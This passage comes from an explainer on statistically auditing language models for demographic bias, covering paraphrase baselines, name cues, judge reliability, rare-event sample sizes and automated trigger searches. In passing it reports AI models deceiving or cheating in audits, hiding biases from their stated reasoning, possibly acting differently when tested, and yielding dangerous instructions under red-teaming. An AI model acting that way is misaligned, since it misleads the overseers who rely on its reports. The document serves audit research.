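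*Compared to What?* measured how often models changed their answers after a patient's gender was swapped and after a sentence was merely reworded, using 919 medical questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. A small DeepSeek model changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance, though 14.9% alone would look alarming. A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, which is weak evidence of a small effect.

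The same paper re-examined a study of medical triage, using two Llama models and four kinds of edit, two to gender and two to writing style. Out of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than resampling did. Only two of these also changed the answers more than a paraphrase did, and both involved the colourful-language edit and the smaller model. An audit that compared the edits only with resampling would have found many effects that were not specific to the cue.

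The paraphrase used for comparison has to change about as much text as the cue does. On one triage question, rewording 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of answers, while rewording 60% flipped 14%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore make a one-word cue look harmless. Paraphrases can also change the meaning by accident, which makes a real bias harder to detect. The triage tests had only 100 cases, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

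Most of these comparisons also ignore the direction of the changes. If changing a patient from male to female flipped as many answers as a paraphrase does, but the flips nearly always led to less treatment, the flip rates would match even though women would be worse off. In the test on biographies described earlier, changing the person from male to female lowered the odds that a model would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%, but flipped under 1% more answers than a paraphrase did. A paraphrase baseline helps show whether an effect is specific to a cue, but auditors also need a signed measure to see which group is worse off.

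### More than two groups

Auditors can easily make a different mistake when they compare several groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models identical profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the name to suggest one of three racial groups and one of two genders. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores by the typical difference between two repeated calls. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity.

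Most of that ratio came from comparing a range of six scores with a range of two. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is usually larger than the gap between two. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, two calls differ by 4.5 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six calls differ by 10.1, a ratio of 2.25 without any bias. Auditors can correct for this by comparing the spread across the six groups with the spread across six repeated calls.

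Morla and colleagues also used a randomisation test. They shuffled the group labels among the six scores for each profile, recalculated the group averages, and repeated this 10,000 times. If names make no difference, the real labels should produce group differences similar to those from shuffled labels. For hiring decisions, the differences were larger than shuffling would usually produce in four combinations of model and instructions, and names suggesting White men received the lowest scores in each. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction in hiring. The effects were only 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls, too small to detect by comparing spreads.

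### First-Person Fairness in Chatbots

Eloundou and colleagues applied the paired test to real chats in 2024. They took 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus users, each the first message of a chat. They removed personal details and generated new answers as though the users had different names. The model received the name either as a stored memory or through Custom Instructions, a profile users can write about themselves.

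A language model sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. These tasks covered about 30% of real prompts, and a separate random sample represented chats in general. The study tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, using 30 names to compare genders and 320 to compare combinations of gender and race.

GPT-4o served as the model judge, meaning a language model that scores or compares another model's answers. It saw a prompt and two answers, but not which name had received which. It then decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype and, if so, which way round. The judge rated every pair in both orders. The overall score was

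H = P(forward stereotype) − P(reverse stereotype)

A forward stereotype means that the woman really did receive the stereotypically female answer, and a reverse stereotype means that the man did.

In one prompt, a user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model picked each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of pairs would give the education answer to the woman and the engineering answer to the man. Another quarter would do the opposite, so the two would cancel and H would be zero. In the results for GPT-4o mini, however, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as forward ones across tasks, so chance explains little of the bias that the judge found.

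The rates given earlier, under 0.1% on random chats and over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories, are values of H. Open-ended tasks such as stories produced the highest rates, but no model other than GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 1% on any task. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the model received the name through a stored memory as when it received it through Custom Instructions. The study found no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity.

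Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. On a selection of tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. Because this compares stages of the same model, it is better evidence about post-training than Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. The study used names, which are an indirect cue, so the result is also evidence against the idea that post-training reduces bias only when a prompt names a group openly. But the result may not extend to race or dialect, and other fixes made at the same stage may explain part of the drop.

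Outsiders can't rerun the study because OpenAI tested its own products on private data, but OpenAI published the text that places a name in Custom Instructions so that others can use the method. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, acknowledges that not everyone shares their name and that other information about users probably matters too. At the time, ChatGPT had a user's name in about 15% of their chats. Later research has mostly examined whether the study's tools, particularly names and model judges, measure what auditors want to measure.

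### How far to trust a model judge

No team of people could read hundreds of thousands of answer pairs, so large audits of free text depend on model judges. To check theirs, Eloundou and colleagues had people rate a small sample of pairs, 50 in the case of gender. They also tried judges from other companies. This table gives the correlation between each judge and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship:

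| Stereotypes tested | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The study's gender results are therefore more trustworthy than its racial ones. A low rate of stereotypes about Hispanic users might mean that the model was fair, or that the judge missed stereotypes that people would have noticed. Llama did better on that comparison, but the samples are too small to show that it judges race better in general. These judges are all old now, so an auditor using a newer one would need to repeat the check.

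A judge's random mistakes usually make bias look smaller. If a judge mislabels 10% of answers regardless of the group, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 16 points. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can create a gap. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) notes that a judge's ratings can depend on the order, length and style of the answers. If one group tends to receive longer answers, a judge that favours length will report a difference in quality even where there is none, and a larger sample won't correct this.

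When the judge in the OpenAI study was shown which answer had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem, but the judge's ratings of style were still overconfident. It rated one answer to a grammar question as certainly using simpler language, while people slightly preferred the other. Eloundou and colleagues therefore treat their findings about style, such as slightly simpler language for women, as a proof of concept.

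### What else a name carries

An auditor may swap Emily for Lakisha to change a user's apparent race, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name can also suggest ancestry and class. When Morla and colleagues asked models what the names in their test implied, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred closely tracked race. A difference in a model's answers for the two names could therefore be a response to class. A user who gets worse advice because a model takes her name as a sign of poverty is still harmed, but the auditor can't conclude that race alone caused it.

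The popularity of a name is another confounder. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, popularity affected the choice more than racial association did. Names also differ in how many tokens a model splits them into, and *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* argues that auditors should check this before interpreting a difference. Matching names on popularity, length and perceived class helps, though Morla and colleagues doubt that any name-based audit can completely separate race from class.

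The kind of cue an audit uses can change its conclusion. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled race through a name presented as a stored memory, as in the OpenAI study, or through a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". Names and earlier conversations usually produced little average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and plain statements often produced a larger one. OpenAI's low figures for names are therefore weak evidence about users identified by other cues.

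The direction of the difference also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results for race. On average, an auditor who relied on one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority could be wrong, especially since the study used three lists of names that gave almost identical results and may have determined the majority.

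Tonneau and colleagues found part of the explanation by asking the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a plain statement of race but only 9.7% of the time from dialect. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. It seems to have responded to the language itself, so telling such a model to ignore race might not stop it from treating speakers of the dialect differently. The researchers recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately.

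Finding no bias with one cue does not rule out bias with another. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) warn in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* that a model may look unbiased when an auditor swaps only explicit gender words but still react to other words that imply gender.

### When rewording reverses the result

The wording around the cue can also affect the result. In the OpenAI study, changing "5" to "some" in the request for ECE projects removed the difference between the two names. An auditor who had tried only one of those wordings would have been confident that there was a bias or that there was none, depending on which one they tried.

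Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested this more systematically by asking six open models to complete sentences about physical attributes such as long hair. One version asked for the first "word" that came to mind and another for the first "gendered pronoun". Changes like this, or adding an explicit instruction, moved the models' pronoun choices by about 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Prompts that looked more like a bias test produced more "they" and less "he". Minimal changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias.

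Some of this is expected because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for any word. But the consistent move towards "they" is a problem for auditors, because if a model gives more neutral answers whenever a prompt resembles a test, the test will underestimate the bias that users encounter. Prompts taken from real chats reduce this risk.

Some results hold when the prompt is reworded. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how learning a person's identity changed models' decisions in moral dilemmas. The researchers repeated part of the test with three other phrasings, on six models and 20 dilemmas, and found that the imbalance between decisions for and against the person was not specific to the original phrasing. But four phrasings are a small sample of the ways people write, and all four stated the identity openly, so they would not reveal a bias that appears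 only when the model has to infer the identity.

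## How many queries does it take to measure a rare bias?

Most of the gaps described so far were several percentage points wide, and a few thousand answers are enough to detect a gap of that size. Some biases are much rarer. If a chatbot gives a slanted answer once in 10,000 replies, an auditor who checks 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of finding none. The number of queries an auditor needs depends mainly on how often those queries trigger the bias, so choosing queries that are more likely to trigger it can help more than sending more queries.

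### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor checks n answers and finds no bias. The true rate p may still be above zero. If the answers are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. This gives the rule of three:

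p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean answers, the auditor can rule out a rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes 30,000 clean answers. If one answer is biased, the upper bound on the rate after n answers rises to about 4.7/n, so the auditor needs about 47,000 answers to rule out a rate above 0.01%.

The rule assumes that the answers are independent and come from the traffic the auditor wants to describe. Sending 300 prompts 100 times each gives 30,000 answers, but if each prompt either always or never triggers the bias, finding no biased answers only shows that fewer than about 1% of prompts trigger it.

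The rule also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge misses half of the biased answers, the bound doubles. False alarms are also a problem. At a true rate of 0.01%, 30,000 answers would include only three biased ones, but a judge that wrongly flags one fair answer in 1,000 would flag about 30 fair ones. With a bias this rare, people need to check the flagged answers.

### Certified bounds

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) use similar reasoning to issue what they call certificates. Their method, LLMCert-B, starts with a distribution of prompts the auditor chooses. In one experiment, they asked models to complete 250 unfinished sentences about professions, each for a man and for a woman. They put the same randomly generated text before both versions, and an automatic detector decided whether the two completions showed bias. After 50 such draws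 for a sentence, they used the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for yes-or-no data, to calculate a range for the probability of an unbiased result.

With 50 clean draws, the 95% interval runs from about 93% to 100%. It is slightly wider than the rule of three gives because it allows for error on both sides. A model with this certificate could still show bias in one pair out of 14. Raising the lower limit to 99.99% would take about 37,000 clean draws, so certification doesn't reduce the sampling needed to rule out rare biases.

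A certificate can still reveal weaknesses that a fixed test misses. GPT-4's completions were unbiased 99.8% of the time with no added text and 99.9% of the time after a well-known jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. When the researchers randomly mixed in instructions from other jailbreaks and altered some of the tokens, the certified range for the rate of unbiased completions fell to between 80% and 96% on average. A certificate applies only to the distribution of prompts the auditor chose, and few ordinary users write prompts like these. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

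The interval also covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the detector, which agreed with people's judgements in 76% of cases. *Lumos* (2025), a later paper on certifying language-model systems, describes the same test with the detector as an external component, so an auditor could substitute a better one. An auditor could also use the same random draws to generate both answers, as in work that *Compared to What?* cites, to keep random variation from looking like bias, but this requires control over how the model picks its tokens.

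### Comparing two rare rates

Auditors usually want to know whether one group fares worse than another, which takes more data than bounding a single rate. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if the groups had equal rates. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

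Suppose 0.01% of the answers one group gets are biased, and 0.02% of the answers another group gets. The second rate is twice the first, but an auditor needs about 235,000 answers per group to detect the difference. If all the biased answers come from a known 1% of queries, such as those about eviction, the rates among those queries are 1% and 2%, and the auditor needs only about 2,300 answers per group.

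Each test would find roughly 23 biased answers in one group and 46 in the other. The larger test needs a hundred times as many answers because 99% of its queries are on subjects where the bias never appears.

An auditor who does not know where the bias appears can send more queries instead, but the number needed rises quickly as the gap between groups shrinks. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers required, and telling a rate of 0.010% from one of 0.011% would take more than 16 million answers per group. Even a rough idea of where to look greatly reduces this number. If the auditor picks a topic that makes up 1% of queries but contains half of the biased answers, the rates within it are 0.5% and 1%, and about 4,700 answers per group will reveal the difference. This sample would not cover the other half of the biased answers.

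The formula is for two separate samples, and an auditor using counterfactual pairs may need fewer answers.

### OpenAI's estimate of political bias

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any signs of political bias. It got this figure by applying its evaluation method, which uses a model judge, to a representative sample of real traffic (*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, 2025).

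The denominator is all responses, and most people who ask for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet give the model no occasion for political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted queries are. If all the biased responses were answers to political queries, the highest possible rate among those queries would be 0.01% divided by their share of traffic:

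| Political queries as a share of all queries | Highest rate of bias among them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of ChatGPT's answers are political, so a reader can't tell whether ChatGPT showed bias in fewer than one political answer in 1,000 or in as many as one in ten.

OpenAI doesn't give the sample size either. A sample of 30,000 responses, all showing no bias, would have supported an upper bound of 0.01% on the overall rate. But if 1% of those responses were political, only 300 would be evidence about political answers.

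OpenAI also does not state the score at which a response counts as showing "signs" of bias. The judge's scale runs from 0 to 1, and even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, score above zero, so the estimate depends on the cut-off. The method also scores responses one at a time, so it would not detect a disparity between two users' answers if each looks acceptable on its own.

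People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. With one response per message, 0.01% of responses is over 250,000 a day.

Today's volume is probably higher. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 and 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to an OpenAI executive quoted in the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the total is about 4.3 billion a day, and 0.01% of that is 430,000. Use per person may also have grown, since *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. These counts are upper limits and assume that the 2025 estimate still holds for newer models.

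### False alarms when auditors test many conditions

An auditor who doesn't know where a bias lies may test many topics and kinds of user, and some of them will look biased by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real bias, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Testing the 1,000 combinations of topic, user and conversation length mentioned at the start would produce about 50 false alarms. Suppose 30 of them are biased and each test has 80% power. The auditor would find 24 real biases and about 48 false ones, so two thirds of the findings would be wrong.

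The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. In the example with rates of 1% and 2%, the auditor would need about 7,100 answers per group instead of 2,300, or about 14 million answers for all 1,000 combinations. CrowdStrike's result for Tibet has a p-value of roughly 0.03 by the earlier calculation, far above the threshold of 0.0004 that this correction sets for 120 comparisons.

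Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next smallest with 0.05/999, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

An auditor looking for leads may prefer to accept a few false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, published in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. If 40 of the 1,000 combinations pass, the fortieth has a p-value of at most 0.002. On average, no more than 5% of findings will be false, or about two in a list of 40. This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or related in certain positive ways, but can fail under other kinds of dependence.

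An auditor can also search one set of answers for suspicious conditions, then test the most suspicious ones on new answers. If 20 conditions reach the second round, the auditor has to correct for only 20 tests. Using new answers also avoids the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst of many results. The first round needs enough answers to avoid missing real biases.

All of these corrections depend on counting every test, including those that found nothing and were left out of the report. Repeated checks count as tests too. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time.

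### Sampling each topic separately

If auditors can sort queries by topic before sampling, they can use stratified sampling and take more queries from the topics where they expect bias. To estimate the overall rate, they weight each topic's rate by the topic's share of traffic, as in the formula for average disparity.

Suppose that 1% of queries are political and 1% of the answers to them are biased. A random sample of 10,000 answers would contain about 100 political ones, of which perhaps one would be biased. If the auditor instead samples 5,000 political answers and 5,000 others, about 50 of the political answers should be biased, enough to estimate the rate of bias in political answers to within about 0.3 percentage points.

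If none of the 5,000 non-political answers in the other half of the sample is biased, then by the rule of three, the bias rate among them could still be as high as 0.06%. That is six times what the political answers contribute to the overall rate, so the auditor would know much more about political bias than about the overall rate.

Stratified sampling works only if the auditor can sort queries accurately by topic, and estimating the overall rate also requires each topic's share of traffic. A company can sort the queries in its own logs and calculate those shares. An outside auditor can write political prompts and measure the bias in the answers, but can't estimate what share of all responses are biased without the company's data. If the bias depends on something other than topic, such as dialect, sampling by topic saves few queries.

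### Letting earlier answers choose the next query

Auditors can also use the answers they already have to choose their next queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). It applies to systems that give each text a numeric score, such as how toxic a comment is. The auditor needs a pool of texts whose correct labels and groups are known.

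The measure of bias is a difference in ranking accuracy. For each group, the auditor calculates the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. If this is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14. BAFA estimates the gap in a loop:

1. The auditor queries the system on a small starting sample that covers the different groups and labels.
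2. BAFA trains two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far, within a set tolerance. It pushes one towards the largest gap that fits those scores and the other towards the smallest.
3. The two gaps form the ends of an interval. If the interval is narrow enough, BAFA stops and reports the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, it finds the texts on which the two models disagree most, queries the real system on those, and returns to step 2.

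Hartmann and colleagues first tried this on a toxicity classifier that they had deliberately biased by training it on wrong labels for comments about marginalised groups. To get the average error below 0.02, BAFA needed 144 queries and ordinary stratified sampling needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. However, the confidence interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652, so the true ratio could be closer to nine.

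The saving was smaller on a commercial model with no planted bias. To measure bias in how GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from their biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. With an allowed error of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212. But the true gaps were about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed a gap of zero without sending any queries would also have been within 0.05.

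The researchers knew the true gap, so they could see when the error fell below the target. A real auditor doesn't know it and has to rely on the width of BAFA's interval. In the toxicity test, the interval contained the true gap over 95% of the time, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is very different from the small models that imitate it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore warn against treating the interval as a guarantee in such cases. The repeated training also takes a lot of computing time, which may cancel out part of the saving for a small organisation.

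BAFA measures a gap across a whole pool of texts, so its results don't mean that 144 queries could replace the 30,000 needed to bound a rare event. It could also miss a rare trigger. If neither of the small models has seen a word that changes the real system's behaviour, their predictions for texts containing that word may agree and both be wrong, and nothing would lead BAFA to query those texts.

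### Forecasting from a small sample

A test that finds no bad answers can still show how close the model came to giving one. Two prompts may both get an acceptable answer in a test, even though one would produce a bad answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability of a bad answer to each query and uses the highest values to predict how a model will behave over many more queries.

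Let p_n be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it often follows the pattern

−ln p_n = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries go wrong at least 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 0.1% of the time. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. Extending the pattern predicts that one query in 10,000 will go wrong at least 0.56% of the time, and one in 100,000 about 2% of the time.

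The researchers tested this by trying to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but with that margin, a forecast of 1% could correspond to a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

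An auditor who sees only finished answers also has to send each query many times. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most of their tests by calculating the probability of a particular harmful output directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test that did use repeated queries, they collected 100 answers per query, and 500 for some substances. At 100 answers per query, 900 queries would require 90,000 answers.

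The main experiments covered dangerous information and misaligned actions, such as seeking power, but not bias. The method should be easiest to apply to biases that a judge can recognise in a single answer, such as an ethnic slur. To measure a disparity between two groups, the auditor would have to estimate a probability for each version of every prompt, and small errors in the two estimates could hide the difference between them.

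The forecast also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, and that the test is large enough to include some of the risky kind. If a trigger appears in one query out of 50,000, a sample of 900 has less than a 2% chance of containing it. If the sample doesn't contain it, the ten riskiest queries would be risky for unrelated reasons, and a forecast based on them could miss the trigger.

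## How can auditors find a trigger that nobody has listed?

Most of the tests described so far start from a list of suspected triggers. CrowdStrike, for example, guessed in advance that mentioning Tibet or Falun Gong might affect DeepSeek's code. An auditor with no such guess could try to test every combination of features a request might have, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Twenty such features, such as whether the user mentions a child or writes in dialect, give 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. In the earlier example, telling a rate of 1% from one of 2% took about 2,300 answers in each of two groups. Repeating that comparison for every combination would take nearly five billion answers.

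A real trigger probably depends on only a few of these features. Just 800 conditions involve one or two of the 20, so an auditor could test them all, but somebody still has to think of the right 20 features.

### Fair to each group, unfair where groups overlap

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) studies an easier version of the problem, in which the auditor already knows the features. One example is a classifier that approves only Black men and White women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it approves half the people of each race and half of each gender. An auditor who tested race and gender separately would find nothing wrong, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman and every White man.

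This can also happen by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes follow-up experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often satisfied fairness tests for each listed group but left substantial gaps where groups overlapped.

Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a group g as

P(g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate|

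where P(g) is the group's share of the population. Estimating this for many groups takes surprisingly little data, because each decision counts towards many groups at once. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 2,000 decisions are enough to estimate the share of people who belong to one particular group and get approved, to within 3 percentage points. For a million groups at once, about 9,800 are enough. The drawback is that small groups count for little, so this measure dilutes rare conditions much as an ordinary average does.

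The main obstacle is computing time. A computer can check a million groups one by one, but 50 features define about 10^15 groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as the learning-theory problem of finding a simple rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. The search is therefore computationally hard in the worst case, even when the groups are simple combinations of features.

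The proof also suggests a practical method, because ordinary prediction models often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. An auditor can train one to predict the system's decisions from people's attributes. If its predictions are accurate, the auditor can examine the group of people it predicts the system will reject. Kearns and colleagues used this kind of method on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. The auditor should then check whether the group is also treated unfairly in new data, since anyone can define an unfairly treated group after the fact, such as everyone the system got wrong.

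### Letting a model propose the conditions

A chatbot request doesn't come with a table of attributes, so an auditor first has to decide which features to look for. Arcuschin and colleagues gave this job to a language model. Their automated search looks for biases that affect a model's decisions but that the model does not cite as reasons:

1. The program groups the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each.
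2. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes concepts that might sway a biased person. For each concept, it writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it.
3. A model uses the instructions to write two versions of an application, and a judge discards concepts whose versions also differ in other ways.
4. The model under test decides on the original applications and explains its reasoning. If it cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the program drops that concept.
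5. The model decides on both versions of about 200 applications, and the sample doubles at each later stage. The program compares the flips with McNemar's test, corrected for the number of concepts, and drops any concept that the model cites in more than 30% of flipped pairs.
6. The program stops testing a concept early if the evidence is already overwhelming, or if the chance of reaching significance has fallen below 1%.

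These repeated checks could cause extra false alarms, so the program uses a much stricter threshold early on. With 50 concepts, the p-value threshold is about 0.000003 halfway through the data and 0.001 at the end. Overall, early stopping saved about a third of the queries.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found 52 significant effects, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. Some of these are versions of the same bias. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring appears four times because the program tested several ways of signalling gender. Most of the effects concern gender or race, and all of those favour women or minority groups, as in Karvonen and Marks's study, which used the same résumés.

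The search also found biases that the earlier study had not tested for. QwQ-32B invited candidates to interview more often when their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job did not require it. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in formal language. In the published example, the casual applicant wanted to "just relax and have some great times" on holiday, while the formal one wanted a "much-needed" holiday with family. The rewrite changed the reason for the loan as well as the tone, so the judge in step 3 misses some confounders.

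The researchers tested whether the Spanish effect was about language skills by comparing Spanish with French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models responded partly to ethnicity. But each comparison used only 200 pairs, none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and QwQ-32B was not tested.

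### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

In the religion test mentioned earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application, treating the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across all flipped decisions, Claude cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

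That figure is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than it seems, because many flips would have happened regardless of religion. The reported gap and p-value imply roughly the counts used earlier to illustrate McNemar's test, so religion needs to explain only about 93 of the 355 flips. If Claude cited religion only when it made a difference, it could have cited it in nearly half of those 93 cases. The evidence that religion affected approvals doesn't depend on how often Claude cited it.

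An auditor who wants to find every bias should also keep the concepts that the program drops because the model mentions them openly. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised a model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported effects. The program excluded this result because the model cited language skills 79% of the time. The program reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in university admissions, but it had dropped 87% of the concepts at the start because Grok mentioned them so often.

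### Searching for risky kinds of question

Arcuschin and colleagues start with a known task, but the users of a general chatbot can ask about anything. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that search for descriptions of queries that tend to produce bad answers. One method keeps the five queries with the worst answers so far and asks a language model what they have in common. It then generates new queries that share only some of those features, along with some random ones, and again keeps the five with the worst answers. The method concentrates on features of queries that have already produced bad answers, so it doesn't have to check every combination.

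With a budget of 102,400 queries per search, the researchers found some surprising categories. When asked in Russian for a set number of drawbacks of Paris, Claude 3.5 Haiku often listed "aggressive migrants". When asked for funny names for women's courses, Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist stereotypes. These categories are leads for further testing. To learn whether asking in Russian matters, for example, an auditor would need to send the same questions in other languages. Like OpenAI's estimate of political bias, the search scores each answer on its own, so it can miss disparities between users.

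Transluce, a non-profit research lab, instead searches for individual prompts. It uses reinforcement learning to train "investigator agents" to write prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. Rahn and colleagues argue that methods like this find real failures, but often through precise wording that ordinary users are unlikely to send. A category covering thousands of plausible questions is more useful to an auditor of everyday bias than one very effective prompt.

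### Agents that hold a conversation

To look for triggers that appear only after several messages, auditors can use Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditor model receives a short instruction describing a situation to explore, plays the user, and adapts its messages to the answers it gets. It can also go back and try a different message. A judge model then scores the conversation. In the original release, 111 such instructions brought out deception and other misbehaviour across 14 models. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of AI companies.

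Bloom, a related tool, measures how often a model shows a behaviour that the auditor has already named (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). It writes many scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, runs them and reports the share that a judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. An auditor could therefore use Petri to find a suspicious behaviour and Bloom to measure how often it occurs.

The choice of auditor model can affect which biases an audit finds. When Gupta and colleagues asked different models to write questions for a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. An audit that used only one of these sets could miss a bias that appears when users' questions have a different slant.

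Both tools normally score one conversation at a time. To find unequal treatment, an auditor would have to run the same scenarios with two kinds of simulated user and compare the scores. But because the simulated user adapts to each answer, the two conversations may soon be about different things. Bloom can also send fixed single messages, which makes counterfactual pairs possible, but single messages can't reveal triggers that build over several turns.

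Models may also behave differently if they can tell that a conversation is a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how realistic Petri's coding audits looked. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The added realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated on the tasks, so the artificial setting may have had little effect on cheating in this case.

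### What ordinary people notice

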